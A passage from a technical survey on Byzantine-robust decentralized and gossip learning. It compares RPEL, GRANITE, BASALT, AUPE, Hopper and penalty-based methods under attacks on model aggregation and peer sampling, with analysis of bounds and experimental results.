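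On MNIST, RPEL also did better than CS+, the geometric trimmed sum and ClippedGossip with its adaptive radius, all run on fixed random graphs with the same number of messages. The advantage was largest on the sparsest graphs and for the honest node with the worst model. However, RPEL used a different robust rule as well as changing neighbours, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The experiments also did not check that the honest nodes in the fixed graphs remained connected, so these graphs may have violated the other methods' assumptions. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* defends this choice as more realistic than building the honest network first and attaching attackers afterwards.

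### Limits that random contact removes

The proof by Gaucher and colleagues that no general guarantee can cover 2b ≥ μ2 relies on attackers keeping their positions between the honest groups, which they cannot do when contacts are random. With random contacts, the total number of attackers also matters much less than their share. Against 10,000 attackers who choose their positions on a fixed graph, an honest node would need at least 20,001 neighbours to be sure of an honest majority. In a network of 100,000 nodes, thirty random pulls nearly always give an honest majority, even if the attackers take over different nodes in every round, provided they never control more than 10,000 at once.

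Any limit that holds on a complete graph also holds for RPEL, because nodes on a complete graph could run RPEL by leaving most of their links unused. RPEL's threat model allows any number of Byzantine nodes below half, but no algorithm can be error-reducing if they make up a third or more of the network. The error floor from heterogeneity, of order δζ² on a complete graph, also applies to RPEL.

Unlike a fixed graph, RPEL also needs uniform random draws, a direct route between any two nodes, and prompt replies. If messages can be arbitrarily late, a node cannot tell a Byzantine peer that withholds its model from an honest one that is slow. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* does not resolve this case.

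### When attackers corrupt the sampling

In a large network, a node rarely has a full list of members to draw neighbours from. Instead, it relies on a peer-sampling service, a protocol in which each node keeps a short list of identifiers, called its view, and refreshes it by exchanging entries with other nodes. Byzantine nodes can flood these exchanges with each other's identifiers. BRAHMS was designed to resist this, but Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026) report in *AUPE* that under BRAHMS, when 24% of nodes are malicious, their identifiers fill 71% of honest nodes' views.

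*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) presents a gossip-learning system designed to resist attackers that both send harmful models and corrupt the sampling. In its first component, history-aware peer sampling, each node remembers every identifier it has ever received. For each slot in the node's view, a random hash function ranks these identifiers, and the top-ranked one gets the slot. Fresh hash functions keep the view changing. Repeating an identifier does not improve its rank, so flooding helps attackers only by getting Byzantine identifiers into the history before the honest ones.

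The analysis assumes the worst, that every honest node's history contains all B Byzantine identifiers from the start. If C(t) is the expected number of honest identifiers in the history after t rounds, the expected Byzantine share of a view is at most

B(t) = B / (B + C(t)), with C(t) = H − (H − C(0)) e^(−αt/H)

where H is the number of honest nodes and α is the rate at which honest identifiers arrive, repeats included. Take 300 nodes, 30 of them Byzantine, views of 20 and an initial list of 27 honest and three Byzantine identifiers. The formulas for α then give about 13 per round, and the bound falls from 53% at the start to 14% after 20 rounds and 11% after 50. It approaches the true share of 10% but never goes below it.

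The second component turns B(t) into a threshold b(t), the number of neighbours the robust rule treats as possibly Byzantine. It chooses b(t) using a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a random count exceeds its average by a given amount, so that the number of Byzantine neighbours exceeds b(t) with probability at most, say, 0.1%. This guarantee covers one node in one round, whereas RPEL's covers all nodes for the whole of training.

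The threshold is very cautious. For a view of 20 with a Byzantine share of 10%, Belal and colleagues calculate 12, while an exact calculation with the same 0.1% gives 7. With a share of 30%, the formula gives 19, so the trimmed sum discards 19 of the 20 neighbours and the threshold can no longer adapt. The clipped sum is even less suitable, because it clips the 2b longest differences and has no valid radius when 2b is more than 20.

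### GRANITE against BASALT

The experiments used 300 nodes with 20 neighbours each, on MNIST and Purchase100, a set of shopping records. The baseline was BASALT, a peer-sampling protocol that makes honest nodes very unlikely to become isolated but controls the Byzantine share only on average over many rounds. BASALT ran with two moderate thresholds and an extreme threshold of 19.

With 10% Byzantine nodes using the inner product manipulation attack, GRANITE reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 93% on MNIST. BASALT reached 91% with the extreme threshold but failed to converge with the moderate ones. Under the "a little is enough" attack, all versions did well. With 30% Byzantine nodes, every version of BASALT collapsed. Under "a little is enough" on MNIST, BASALT with the extreme threshold learned nothing for dozens of rounds, climbed to 67% and then fell to 0.1% within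 16 rounds. By round 40, 60% of the honest nodes under BASALT were no longer reachable from all the others, whereas GRANITE kept the honest nodes connected.

So at 30%, most of the advantage comes from the history, since GRANITE's threshold should be about the same as that of the extreme BASALT. The evidence for the adaptive threshold is weaker. With 10% Byzantine nodes on MNIST, a fixed threshold of 12 gave the same learning curve as the adaptive one, and a fixed threshold of 8 started slowly but ended at a similar level. GRANITE's claimed tolerance of 30% Byzantine nodes also depends on the aggregation rule, because under inner product manipulation on Purchase100 only the geometric trimmed sum kept performing well.

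Belal and colleagues also report that GRANITE works on graphs up to nine times sparser than the theory requires. This factor comes from comparing GRANITE's 20 neighbours with the 180 that the clipped sum would have to clip if all 90 Byzantine nodes could be neighbours of one honest node. But they leave a convergence theorem for GRANITE to future work, so the evidence for using sparser graphs is results on two small datasets, not an equivalent guarantee.

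Later work shows that a defence based on history can also fail. AUPE counts how often each identifier arrives and gives frequent ones less chance of entering a view. With some help from nodes on trusted hardware, it kept views nearly unbiased in simulations of 10,000 nodes, 26% of them malicious. In *Hopper* (2026), Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère defeated AUPE with a delayed attack. In a network of 1,000 nodes, 20% of them Byzantine, the Byzantine nodes behaved normally for 10,000 rounds, so that their counts matched everyone else's, and then began to flood. Their share of the views rose to about 68% and was still above 20% after another 10,000 rounds. A node that drew 15 peers at the 68% share would get a Byzantine majority 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% at the true share of 20%.

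Hopper addresses this by letting old counts decay. GRANITE should not have this weakness, because it records only whether an identifier has appeared, not how often. But it assumes that attackers cannot invent identities, since each new one would permanently enlarge the Byzantine share of the history.

### Nodes that cannot reach everyone

Mobile devices and robots may have links that come and go, and may be unable to contact arbitrary peers. Peng, Li and Ling (2020) studied this case in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, years before RPEL. They require only that the honest nodes be connected in the average network, which contains every link that keeps reappearing, so the network may be disconnected at any given moment.

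Their method replaces averaging with a penalty on disagreement. In each step, a node follows its own gradient and also moves every coordinate of its model by a fixed amount, the learning rate times λ, towards each current neighbour's value. The distance to that value doesn't matter, so if a node holds 4, a neighbour at 5 and a Byzantine neighbour at 2,990 pull it up by the same amount. This limits how far any one neighbour can move a coordinate in a step. The nodes don't need mixing weights or an estimate of the number of attackers.

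For strongly convex losses, Peng and colleagues prove that the models end up near the honest optimum, within a squared distance that grows with λ² and with the squared number of Byzantine neighbours. The parameter λ must be large enough to keep the honest nodes in agreement. On a fixed graph, the required λ is proportional to 1/√μ2, so a bottleneck, which makes μ2 small, makes the error bound large. If every link is present only 1% of the time, the required λ is 100 times larger. The bound for changing networks also contains a term for honest neighbours, so it stays above zero even without attackers.

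Training went better than expected from these bounds. Thirty nodes, three of them Byzantine, trained a simple classifier on MNIST while each link was active in only 1% or 0.5% of rounds. Accuracy was almost the same as on the fixed network, although the nodes' models differed more when links were active less often. The attackers sent the same vector, with every entry equal to 100, to all their neighbours. A sign-based rule handles this crude attack easily, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle attacks tailored to each victim.

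Attackers can also lie about who is linked to whom. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) has each device score its neighbours on how reliable their links are, how truthful their claims about the network are, and how well their models fit its own data. For example, a device that has just delivered a message to node i must list i among its neighbours. In simulations with 100 mobile devices, 10% to 80% of them Byzantine, honest devices' accuracy on smartphone motion data stayed above 86%. Krum, BALANCE and UBAR did not consistently beat devices that trained alone.

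The attackers in this test claimed links only to one another, so they failed that check in every round and the honest devices gave them no weight. An attacker that listed its victims correctly would pass. The goal was also different, since each device trained a model for its own data. With 80% Byzantine devices, the method did little better than training alone.
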